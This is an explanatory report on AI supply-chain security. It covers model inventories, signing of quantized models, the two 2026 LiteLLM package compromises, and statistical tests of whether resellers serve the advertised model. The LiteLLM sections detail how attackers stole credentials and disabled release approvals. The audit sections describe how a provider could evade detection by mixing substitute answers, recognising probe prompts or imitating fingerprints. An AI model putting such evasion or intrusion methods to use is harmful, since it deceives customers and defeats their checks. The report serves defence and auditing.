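The tool scores each inventory out of 100, with 20 points each for required fields, general metadata and basic facts about the model, 30 for detailed documentation and 10 for outside links. It then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored more than 68.7. Every inventory got full marks for required fields, such as the inventory's own serial number, but on average they earned less than 20% of the points for detailed documentation.

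The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Model pages often describe intended uses in ordinary prose, and a score of zero across almost 98,000 models suggests the tool could not extract them. The results therefore measure what a customer could get automatically, which may be less than the publisher wrote.

A complete inventory could still be wrong. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. Erfan and colleagues mention research tools that create and sign the inventory during training, so it doesn't depend on someone filling it in afterwards.

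### Quantized copies, old versions and poisoned models

Many people run a quantized copy of a model made by a third party, and the original developer's signature does not cover that copy. The third party can sign it, but a dishonest one can also put a valid signature on a tampered copy. A stronger check is to repeat the quantization from the signed original and see whether the hashes of the two copies match.

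*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether their publishers had recorded enough to allow this. None of the 198 that contained weights files met this standard, because each lacked a full record of the software build and type of processor used. Rounding can make the stored weights differ between processors, as it can a model's answers, because some processors multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round twice.

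When Liu and Tsai supplied missing details for four Qwen models, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. In a separate test, one compiler setting made two different types of machine produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make many quantized models checkable by using that setting and recording how they made each file.

Even when the files match, the retailer may have the wrong model. Kliukovkin warns that an attacker who controls the storage can swap in an older version, or a different model, with a valid signature from the same maker. To prevent this, the retailer has to specify the expected version or hash as well as the signer.

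A signature also cannot reveal that someone poisoned a model before its maker signed it. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged one another's training runs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training then continued from the damaged copy, and a signature on the finished model would still have verified. Signing each checkpoint would expose later changes to it but would not detect harmful behaviour learned from bad training data.

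All these checks require access to the files, which the retailer loses when it returns to calling a model through someone else's API. A host can publish a valid signature for one model and load another, and proving remotely which weights are in memory takes special hardware. The retailer still controls the client library and any gateway it runs, but a valid signature on that software doesn't guarantee that it is safe if an attacker has taken over the account that publishes it.

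## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of the open-source gateway LiteLLM twice in 2026, on 24 March and 21 October. In March they uploaded the files with stolen credentials, and in October they made LiteLLM's own release system build and sign them.

Developers use LiteLLM as a code library or as a server. The library lets a program call more than 100 model APIs in OpenAI's request format. The server tracks what each of a company's teams spends and keeps the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and other providers in one database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, points out that a single break-in therefore exposes the company's accounts with all of these providers.

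A company can also have LiteLLM without choosing it, because some frameworks for building AI agents install it automatically. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month.

### March: a tampered security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags for the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub. A tag is a readable label for one version of the code, and whoever controls the repository can move it to different code. Builds that specified an old version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious code.

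LiteLLM's build system installed the malicious Trivy automatically, and the attackers obtained a credential for uploading to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where developers get Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the project's release process and uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Both versions searched the user's machine for API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to the attackers.

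Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program. A mistake in this file exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced his computer's freezing to the new package. His company, FutureSearch, reported the package to PyPI and published a warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The project owner's account then closed the public discussion on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

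LiteLLM says the two versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives a figure of at least two hours, but CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* puts the block at about 11:25 UTC, which fits LiteLLM's figure. LiteLLM still told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the files.

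The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, the automated sequences that assemble and test software. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the estimate reconstructs who may have been exposed rather than counting confirmed victims, and that CloudSEK says it needs independent verification. At Sonatype's figure of three million downloads a day, users would have downloaded LiteLLM about 83,000 times in 40 minutes, counting all versions. The 430,000 pipelines are therefore unlikely to have each fetched a malicious copy from PyPI, although some could have received one from a company's internal cache.

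### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. It moved releases to a separate repository, isolated its builds and began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages of the gateway. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which accepts uploads from a named build system using short-lived credentials. This left no stored upload token to steal, and the October attacker took over the release system instead.

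The sequence below comes from the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), with some exact times from The Hacker News.

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff quickly replaced the file and listed its keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.
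2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub access token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository.
3. That evening, the attacker ran programs in LiteLLM's build system that collected more secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later.
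4. On 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release system take its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection.
5. The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The system published version 1.107.0 to PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the Docker images seven minutes later.

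A release normally needs approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish updates more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, but doing so would have left more obvious traces.

A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, 27 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the version at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to that registry.

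Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package. This is not a count of victims either, because one company's build system can download a package many times. If users were still downloading LiteLLM at March's rate, they downloaded some version of it about 217,000 times while 1.107.0 was on PyPI. Fewer than a quarter of those downloads would have been malicious, probably because many users had asked for a specific older version.

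Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware again ran whenever Python started, and that it also took the provider keys from LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

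### Why a valid signature did not help

LiteLLM acknowledges that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the October version. The pipeline held the signing key and signed whatever it built. After March, LiteLLM had told users how to verify its Docker images and confirm they had the right public key. Someone who followed those instructions on 21 October would still have seen the check succeed.

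A hash supplied with the package is no better. The attackers made the package's list of contents in version 1.82.8 as well as the malicious file, and StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, found that the list included the file with a correct SHA-256 hash.

A provenance record gives the user more to check, because it states how, where and from what someone built the software. The main standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF maintains. It has three build levels:

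- Level 1: the build produces a provenance record.
- Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- Level 3: the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

In March, a user who insisted on a record from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected both malicious versions, because the attackers had bypassed that system. The October compromise would have been harder to catch, because even a Level 3 service could have built version 1.107.0. The build levels make the record difficult to forge but do not make the source code safe. The user would have had to notice that the code came from the lookalike repository. An automatic check could catch this by accepting only "BerriAI/litellm" as the source, provided that the record listed code fetched during the build.

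LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has signed releases without any stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* reproduces a December version's instructions for checking that the signature came from the release workflow in BerriAI/project-releaser. But the October attacker altered the real release repository, so a signature made there would probably have passed this check too. Users need to verify the repository that supplied the code as well as the one that ran the build.

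Companies could also compare the package with the public source code. Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems, says Mozilla.ai recommends this. The March packages did not match the code on GitHub, and the October package would probably have differed from the real repository too. However, few companies could make this comparison for everything they install.

### Which defences would have broken the chain

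The first four defences in the table are LiteLLM's to apply, and the last three are its users'.

| Defence | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed credentials | Only if LiteLLM had replaced its upload token soon after the Trivy attack | Yes, at any time in the 136 days before the break-in |
| Narrow credentials | No, a token limited to uploading LiteLLM was enough | Yes, if the agent platform's token could only propose changes |
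| Isolated builds | Yes, if the scanner ran without access to the upload token | No, the system built the wrong source code |
| Two-person approval | No, the attackers skipped the release process | No, the attacker held two engineers' tokens |
| Provenance check | Yes | Only if it covered the source repository |
| Pinned versions and hashes | Yes, unless the user updated during the attack | Yes, unless the user updated during the attack |
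| Waiting a day before updating | Yes | Yes |

Revoking the key would have been the easiest way to prevent the October attack. Removing a key from view does not help once someone has copied it, and GitHub can keep an overwritten file available to anyone who has its old address. Wang's account still links to the file from May.

In October, two-person approval blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the release repository, but it then failed because one account could switch it off. The highest of SLSA's separate levels for source code requires two people to review changes, but an attacker who has both people's tokens can imitate the review. Approval from a physical device is much harder to imitate, as long as no single account can remove the requirement.

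Pinning means telling the installer to use an exact version of a package instead of the newest. A simple pin fixes the version of LiteLLM but not the versions of the packages it depends on. A lockfile fixes the version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. Portkey's *Moving Fast Has a Security Bill and It Just Came Due* says teams using lockfiles were safe in March. Portkey sells a competing gateway, but the claim is plausible because the malicious code came in new versions that an existing lockfile would not have installed. A developer who updated the lockfile during the attack would have recorded the malicious version and its hash.

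A name that looks fixed, such as a Docker tag, can be repointed to different content. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in October the Docker tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images. A company that had pinned an earlier image by its hash would have kept the clean copy. In March, the official Docker image was unaffected because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it. LiteLLM could also have protected its own build by pinning Trivy to a known hash.

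Waiting to install new versions would have protected users in both attacks, since each malicious release was online for less than three hours. Portkey cites the developer Simon Willison, who argued for such a delay on the day of the March attack. The main drawback is that security fixes also arrive late. LiteLLM worries that attackers can use AI agents to work out a flaw from its public fix before users have updated. It has opened a private registry that gives organisations the most serious fixes before they are published. A sensible policy is therefore to wait at least a day before installing ordinary updates, but to install urgent fixes sooner, after checking them separately.

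If everyone waited to install new releases, nobody would have discovered the March malware as McMahon did, by installing it. But security companies also examine new packages, and one of their researchers reported the October release.

### Cleaning up after a malicious release

If the retailer's refund software had installed version 1.107.0, removing the package would not have been enough. Together, LiteLLM and people who dealt with the two attacks recommend five steps.

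1. Search machines, Docker images and build logs for the affected version, including places where another package installed it.
2. Disconnect the affected machines and keep copies of the evidence.
3. Delete the malicious files before reinstalling. Python's installer is itself a Python program, so running it could start the malware again. The Korean forum post recommends going back to version 1.106.2.
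4. Replace every credential that the affected machines could reach, working from a clean machine, and revoke the old ones.
5. Check cloud and AI accounts for unfamiliar activity since the installation.

The fourth step covers more than the keys stored in LiteLLM, because the October malware also looked for browser passwords and build system credentials. On cloud machines, it requested the temporary credentials for the machine's role.

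Users could not safely wait for a full explanation. LiteLLM published its final account two days after the attack, and the thief had been testing credentials for most of that time. In its early updates, LiteLLM also misidentified the cause, suggesting that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server.

LiteLLM assumed its systems were compromised, so it locked its public registries, removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation, and began revoking every token. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found separate evidence of the activity on 10 October, which supports LiteLLM's decision to look further back than the day of the release. The security company Trail of Bits has since found flaws in LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM is preparing fixes.

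The October malware also installed a backdoor, so the retailer has reason to check that nobody has redirected its requests. It can do this by comparing the gateway's settings with a clean copy. Those settings don't show whether a provider has switched models, so the retailer has to test the model's answers to find out.

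## Statistical tests of which model an API serves

A retailer that cannot see its provider's machines can send the same prompts to the provider's endpoint and to a reference, a source it trusts to run the real model, and compare the answers. The reference can be a copy on the retailer's own computer if the model is open, but it has to be the maker's own API if the model is closed, as Claude is. The real model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so a test has to compare many answers from each source.

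*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats checking which model an API serves as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method. The tester measures the gap between two sets of answers, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same model.

### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two answers are. Their string kernel lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token or character. The MMD then combines three averages:

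MMD = similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If both sides run the same model in the same way, a reference answer resembles an endpoint answer about as much as it resembles another reference answer, and the result is close to zero.

Suppose the retailer asks the reference and the endpoint five times each about a late refund, and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their words match. The reference returns "Your refund is coming" four times and "Your refund was sent" once. The endpoint returns "Your refund was sent" all five times. Two identical answers score 4, and two different ones score 2. The average similarity is 3.2 for pairs of reference answers, 4 for pairs of endpoint answers and 2.4 for mixed pairs. The MMD is therefore 3.2 + 4 − 2 × 2.4 = 2.4.

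The retailer can use a permutation test to judge whether an MMD of 2.4 is large. The retailer pools all ten answers, splits them into two groups of five and recalculates the MMD. If both sets of answers came from the same model, all 252 possible splits are equally likely.

| How the four "is coming" answers fall | Number of deals | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| All four in one group | 12 | 2.4 |
| Three in one group, one in the other | 120 | 0.24 |
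| Two in each group | 120 | −0.48 |

The p-value is the share of deals with an MMD at least as large as the real one, here 12 out of 252, or 4.8%. The retailer would flag the endpoint because this is just under the usual limit of 5%. With only four answers from each side, including three "is coming" answers from the reference and none from the endpoint, the p-value would have been 14%. Real audits have too many possible deals to list, so the software tries hundreds or thousands at random.

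Gao and colleagues tested their method with 25 prompts and ten answers to each. Its median power (the chance of flagging a real difference) was 77.4% against altered versions of five open models. Some versions were quantized, and others were watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.

The test is weaker when it compares characters, which it must do when an API returns text without the tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, it always detected GPT-4o mini and a four-bit copy of the reference. It detected Llama 3.1 70B 75% of the time, but an eight-bit copy of the reference only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

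In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged the 11 that differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

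A test can show that an API's answers differ from the reference model's, but not why. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers also varied less between attempts, which an undisclosed sampling setting could explain even if the model was the same.

### Chosen questions and ranked answers

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for a few questions that would identify the model behind an application. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. They collected about 50 candidates and chose eight that worked well together.

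The candidate prompts included questions about training data, requests that most models refuse, and sentences that mix languages. Even wrong answers can help distinguish models. Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the medium-sized Phi-3 models correctly answer Phi.

LLMmap sends eight questions to an API and converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network, trained on answers from many models under many system prompts, then uses all eight lists to identify the most likely model. It chose correctly among 42 model versions more than 95% of the time. Another version of the tool stores a signature for each model, so testers can add new models without retraining the network. Auditors have since used LLMmap on shadow APIs. However, a dishonest provider can learn to recognise a fixed set of questions.

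Model Equality Testing also sends unusual traffic, because it repeats each prompt about ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method that avoids this by sending each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint only once. The method requires the model's weights.

The tester runs the real model locally and generates 100 answers to each prompt. Each answer's score is the average, over all its tokens, of the natural log of the rank the local model gives each token. A first-choice token counts as ln 1, or 0, and a third-choice token counts as ln 3, or about 1.1.

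The tester then finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. A Cramér–von Mises test sorts the positions, compares them with evenly spaced ones and adds up the squared differences. A large total means the positions bunch together in a way that chance would rarely produce.

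Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test flagged an endpoint, averaged over shares of altered answers from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, 39% to 64% for four-bit copies, and only about 5% for eight-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral.

### The case against text-only tests

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that no software test then available could reliably audit a determined adversary. They first tested small changes, in which eight-bit copies replaced the original models. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version scored about 50% at telling the two apart, the same as guessing. Benchmarks were little better. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at eight bits.

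A provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's answers with answers from its eight-bit copy, Model Equality Testing flagged the mixture no more often than it flagged an honest endpoint. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model.

Even services that ran the model they claimed to run gave inconsistent results. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with random sampling turned off, and no answer exactly matched the one from their local copy of the model. Log probabilities provided the strongest evidence available from software, but many providers did not return them, and checking them required the model's weights. The researchers considered hardware attestation the most robust remedy, if providers would adopt it.

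### Why an honest host can fail

If a host adds a hidden system prompt, the model's answers change even though its weights do not. The test then compares answers to two different prompts.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added a system message to five open models and kept everything else fixed. Even a single space as the message was enough for Model Equality Testing to wrongly flag three of the five. Across three different messages, it wrongly flagged 10 of 15 cases, and the rank-based test wrongly flagged eight. Changes like this are common. Of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% reported token counts that did not match the model's official chat template.

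Formatting can cause a false alarm too. Hugging Face's service left out a space at the start of each Mistral answer, which shifted every character by one position. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test flagged this endpoint every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

Tests can also detect differences in precision. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared hosts that offered the same open model through OpenRouter in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* They could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs, and attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. A host that advertises eight-bit weights could therefore fail a comparison with a 16-bit reference even if it serves exactly what it advertises.

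One remedy is to compare the endpoint with many honest configurations instead of one. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, of the company TokenRhythm Technologies, run the claimed model locally and calculate how surprising each of the endpoint's answers would be if that model had written it. A token's surprisal is its log probability with the sign reversed. For each answer, they calculate:

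z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

In the earlier refund example at temperature 1, where each choice is a single token, looking up the order has a z of about −0.7 and denying the request has a z of about 4. For a real answer, the test adds up these quantities over all the tokens.

An undisclosed temperature setting shifts the z scores of all the answers together. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A different model tends to leave a few such answers even after this adjustment. The researchers generated answers under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and set the limit on this count high enough that no configuration exceeded it.

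The researchers tested 26 endpoints that appeared, from their documentation and behaviour, to serve the advertised model. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The range of configurations affected this rate. When they left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

Tolerating legitimate differences in configuration also makes substitutions harder to detect. With the same range of configurations, neither Model Equality Testing nor the rank-based test could detect a 10% substitution. API-TAIL could, but in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long answers, it still flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt.

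### Facts and tool choices

Other researchers have looked for behaviour that changes less with the prompt. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models give the correct height of Mount Everest, so that question does not distinguish them. A model asked about a very obscure mountain may give a different number each time. *KBF* uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while other models answer differently.

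An audit has four steps.

1. The tester asks the reference to suggest numerical facts, turns them into questions, and keeps those it answers consistently under different prompts and settings.
2. The tester asks the reference again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers.
3. From this count, the tester calculates the highest error rate that the reference could plausibly have, with 99% confidence.
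4. The tester puts the same questions to the endpoint and flags it if it makes significantly more errors than that rate allows.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of its 224 questions (about three). The allowed rate is about 4.4% (ten questions). One reseller's Sonnet endpoint gave different answers to 13.4% of the questions (about 30) and failed. Another differed on 5.4% (about 12) but passed, because chance could easily explain two questions over the limit.

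Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial endpoints, using between 105 and 681 questions for each. They considered only substitutions that could plausibly benefit a provider, which excluded most swaps to a more expensive model. KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons with no substitution. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, cost about $0.67, not including the cost of creating the questions.

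KBF's developers then compared several methods on five models with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents. The results support Wang and colleagues' warning about hidden prompts, although the developers set up the rival tests themselves.

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS, the method of Zhang and colleagues | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
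| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

AgentProv, the method of Wang and colleagues, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event, and records which one the model calls. Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, probably because of their training. The method suits services like the retailer's refund software, which may receive a tool call with no text to compare.

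A full AgentProv audit runs 20 tasks 50 times each, with the tools in random order. It compares how often the two models chose each tool and applies a permutation test to the difference. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never flagged a model compared with itself. In the experiment with added system messages, it wrongly flagged one case in 15.

### How many probes a mixed endpoint requires

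A provider that uses a substitute model for only a tenth of its answers gives the tester far less evidence than one that does so for all of them. IRIS addresses this by prompting for short random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from the reference model and possible substitutes scores how atypical each new answer is for the reference model. An answer that scores above a set threshold is called a "tell".

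Suppose the provider substitutes a fraction e of requests, and each probe that reaches the substitute produces a tell with probability q. A single probe then exposes the provider with probability eq. The chance that m probes all miss is (1 − eq)^m, which is at most exp(−eqm). To bring the chance of a miss down to d, the tester therefore needs about

m = ln(1/d) / (eq)

With e = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 0.05, this is 3.0 divided by 0.05, or about 60 probes. The table compares the formula with Zhang and colleagues' results for 17 models accessed through OpenRouter. Their figures are the number of probes needed for a mixed endpoint to look more suspicious than an honest one at least 95% of the time, for the median pair of models.

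| Share of requests substituted | Probes by the formula, with q = 0.5 and d = 0.05 | Probes in the IRIS experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | About 64 |
| 10% | 60 | About 32 |
| 20% | 30 | About 16 |
| 40% | 15 | About 8 |

The two columns use different standards of success, but in both the number of probes halves when the substituted share doubles. This holds only if the real model almost never produces a tell. If it produced one in every 100 probes on average, an endpoint serving only the real model would have a 45% chance of producing at least one tell in 60 probes. The tester would then have to count tells and check whether there were more than the real model would be expected to produce. When two models give very similar answers, the number of probes grows with 1/e², so halving the substituted share quadruples the number needed.

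Before contacting the endpoint, IRIS estimates q and the rate of false tells from labelled answers, so the tester can find out whether an audit is affordable. Its standard audit counts tells, which costs more but limits false alarms.

All four of the 2026 methods have results for mixed endpoints, which the researchers simulated by combining answers from known models.

| Method | Requests | Result | False alarms |
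|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, IRIS | 80 | Caught 30% substitution 85% of the time on average | 1.7% |
| Fang and colleagues, KBF | Two rounds of questions | Reached a 95% catch rate at 15–34% substitution by a budget model, or 22–55% by one of the same class | Limit set at 5% |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentProv | 1,000 | Caught 70% substitution in both pairs tested, but missed 50% in both | Limit set at 5% |
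| Mei and colleagues, API-TAIL | 200 | Caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% |

The IRIS result excludes 54 of 272 model pairs because their answers were too hard to tell apart. Many of these pairs were closely related models. AgentProv's weak result matters for the retailer because a provider could use a different model for half of its answers and still pass the test.

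### Where the objections still hold

The later results weaken the argument that mixing models defeats text-only tests. When the substitute is a different model, testers can often detect a 10% to 30% share with a few hundred requests. Cai and colleagues tested a particularly hard case by mixing a model with its own eight-bit copy.

Closely related models are still hard to tell apart. When the answers were long, API-TAIL almost never detected the previous release of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, it flagged only 7% of audits. On eight-bit copies, the rank-based test did no better than the methods Cai and colleagues had criticised.

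More sensitive tests would not completely solve the quantization problem, since they would also flag more honest hosts. API-TAIL counts eight-bit and four-bit weights as honest configurations, which helps it avoid false alarms but makes it unsuitable for enforcing a promise of 16 bits. A retailer that cares about precision needs a reference with the promised precision and the host's system prompt and settings, details it can get only if the host cooperates.

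Testers are getting better at hiding their probes. Fang and colleagues generated 3,696 new questions for six leading models for about $7, and their method still worked after a cheap model reworded the questions as ordinary requests. But a determined provider can make one model imitate another's fingerprint. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some probes private and replacing them regularly, because imitation that worked on known probes failed on new ones. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tested their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

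Real endpoints provide less certain evidence than simulations because nobody outside the provider knows which model an endpoint serves. KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of the flagged endpoints were for Claude models. A 5% false-alarm rate would explain only one or two flags. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, KBF flagged five of the cheaper endpoints and one of the more expensive ones. This pattern is consistent with some resellers cutting costs, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take independent evidence. A retailer with a flagged endpoint should therefore ask about system prompts and precision, then repeat the audit with a test that uses a different kind of behaviour.

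For closed models, every comparison also relies on the maker's API as the reference. The retailer can show that a reseller's Claude differs from Anthropic's, but not that Anthropic itself is serving the model it names. From outside, the retailer can at most save Anthropic's answers and check whether later ones have changed.

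## Audits of resellers and gateways in 2026

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany audited shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*, using two of these tests, LLMmap and Model Equality Testing. To count as a shadow API, a service had to use its own credentials, leave its upstream route undocumented, and sell closed models in regions where their makers block access. This definition excludes OpenRouter and gateways that companies run with their own keys.

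The researchers looked for these services in code published with academic papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that called language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, and for each new address that turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. The code still gave the official model's name, so readers would assume the results described that model. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

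### Fingerprints of 24 endpoints

Between September and December 2025, the researchers closely tested eight models on each of three of the services, which they call A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap matched 11 of these (45.83%) to the wrong model. It matched three more to the right model, but those endpoints' answers were over 25% further from the model's stored pattern than the official API's answers.

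| What the answers resembled | Endpoints | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 4 | GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B (A and E), GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B (H), DeepSeek-Chat resembled Gemma 2 9B (H) |
| Another DeepSeek version or mode | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat (A and H), DeepSeek-Chat resembled an older release (A) |
| A more expensive model | 4 | GPT-4o-mini resembled GPT-4o (A), GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5 (H), Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash (A and E) |

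Cost-cutting does not easily explain the four matches to more expensive models. GPT-5 costs five times as much as GPT-5-mini, so a seller has little reason to serve it in place of the smaller model. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, or the service may have redirected an old model's name to a newer model. Service A could have afforded to redirect Gemini 2.0 Flash this way, because it charged about seven times Google's price for that model.

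To measure the tests' error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap gave a false alarm 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed a substitute 18.67% of the time.

At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. Real services may cause more false alarms, because Fang and colleagues found that varied prompts and settings made LLMmap much less reliable.

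Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is running. They call an endpoint's advertised name a "deceptive model claim" when its fingerprint matches another model, without claiming to know what the operator intended. They limit their findings on model identity to services A, E and H. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes the work as an audit of 17 services that found widespread swapping, but the researchers did not test the other 14 services' answers.

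### When identity and quality disagree

LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at services A, E and H, though A's answers were unusually far from the stored pattern. But on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, Google's own API answered 1,067 correctly (83.82%), while A, E and H answered 470, 475 and 466 correctly (about 37%). On a legal test, the three services scored 40 to 43 percentage points below Google's API.

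The researchers suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. That should also have changed the answers on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, but Model Equality Testing could not distinguish any of the three services from Google's API on those questions. Model Equality Testing misses too many substitutions for this result to rule out the explanation. The three services' MedQA scores are so close that they probably have a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a request setting that all three handled the same way.

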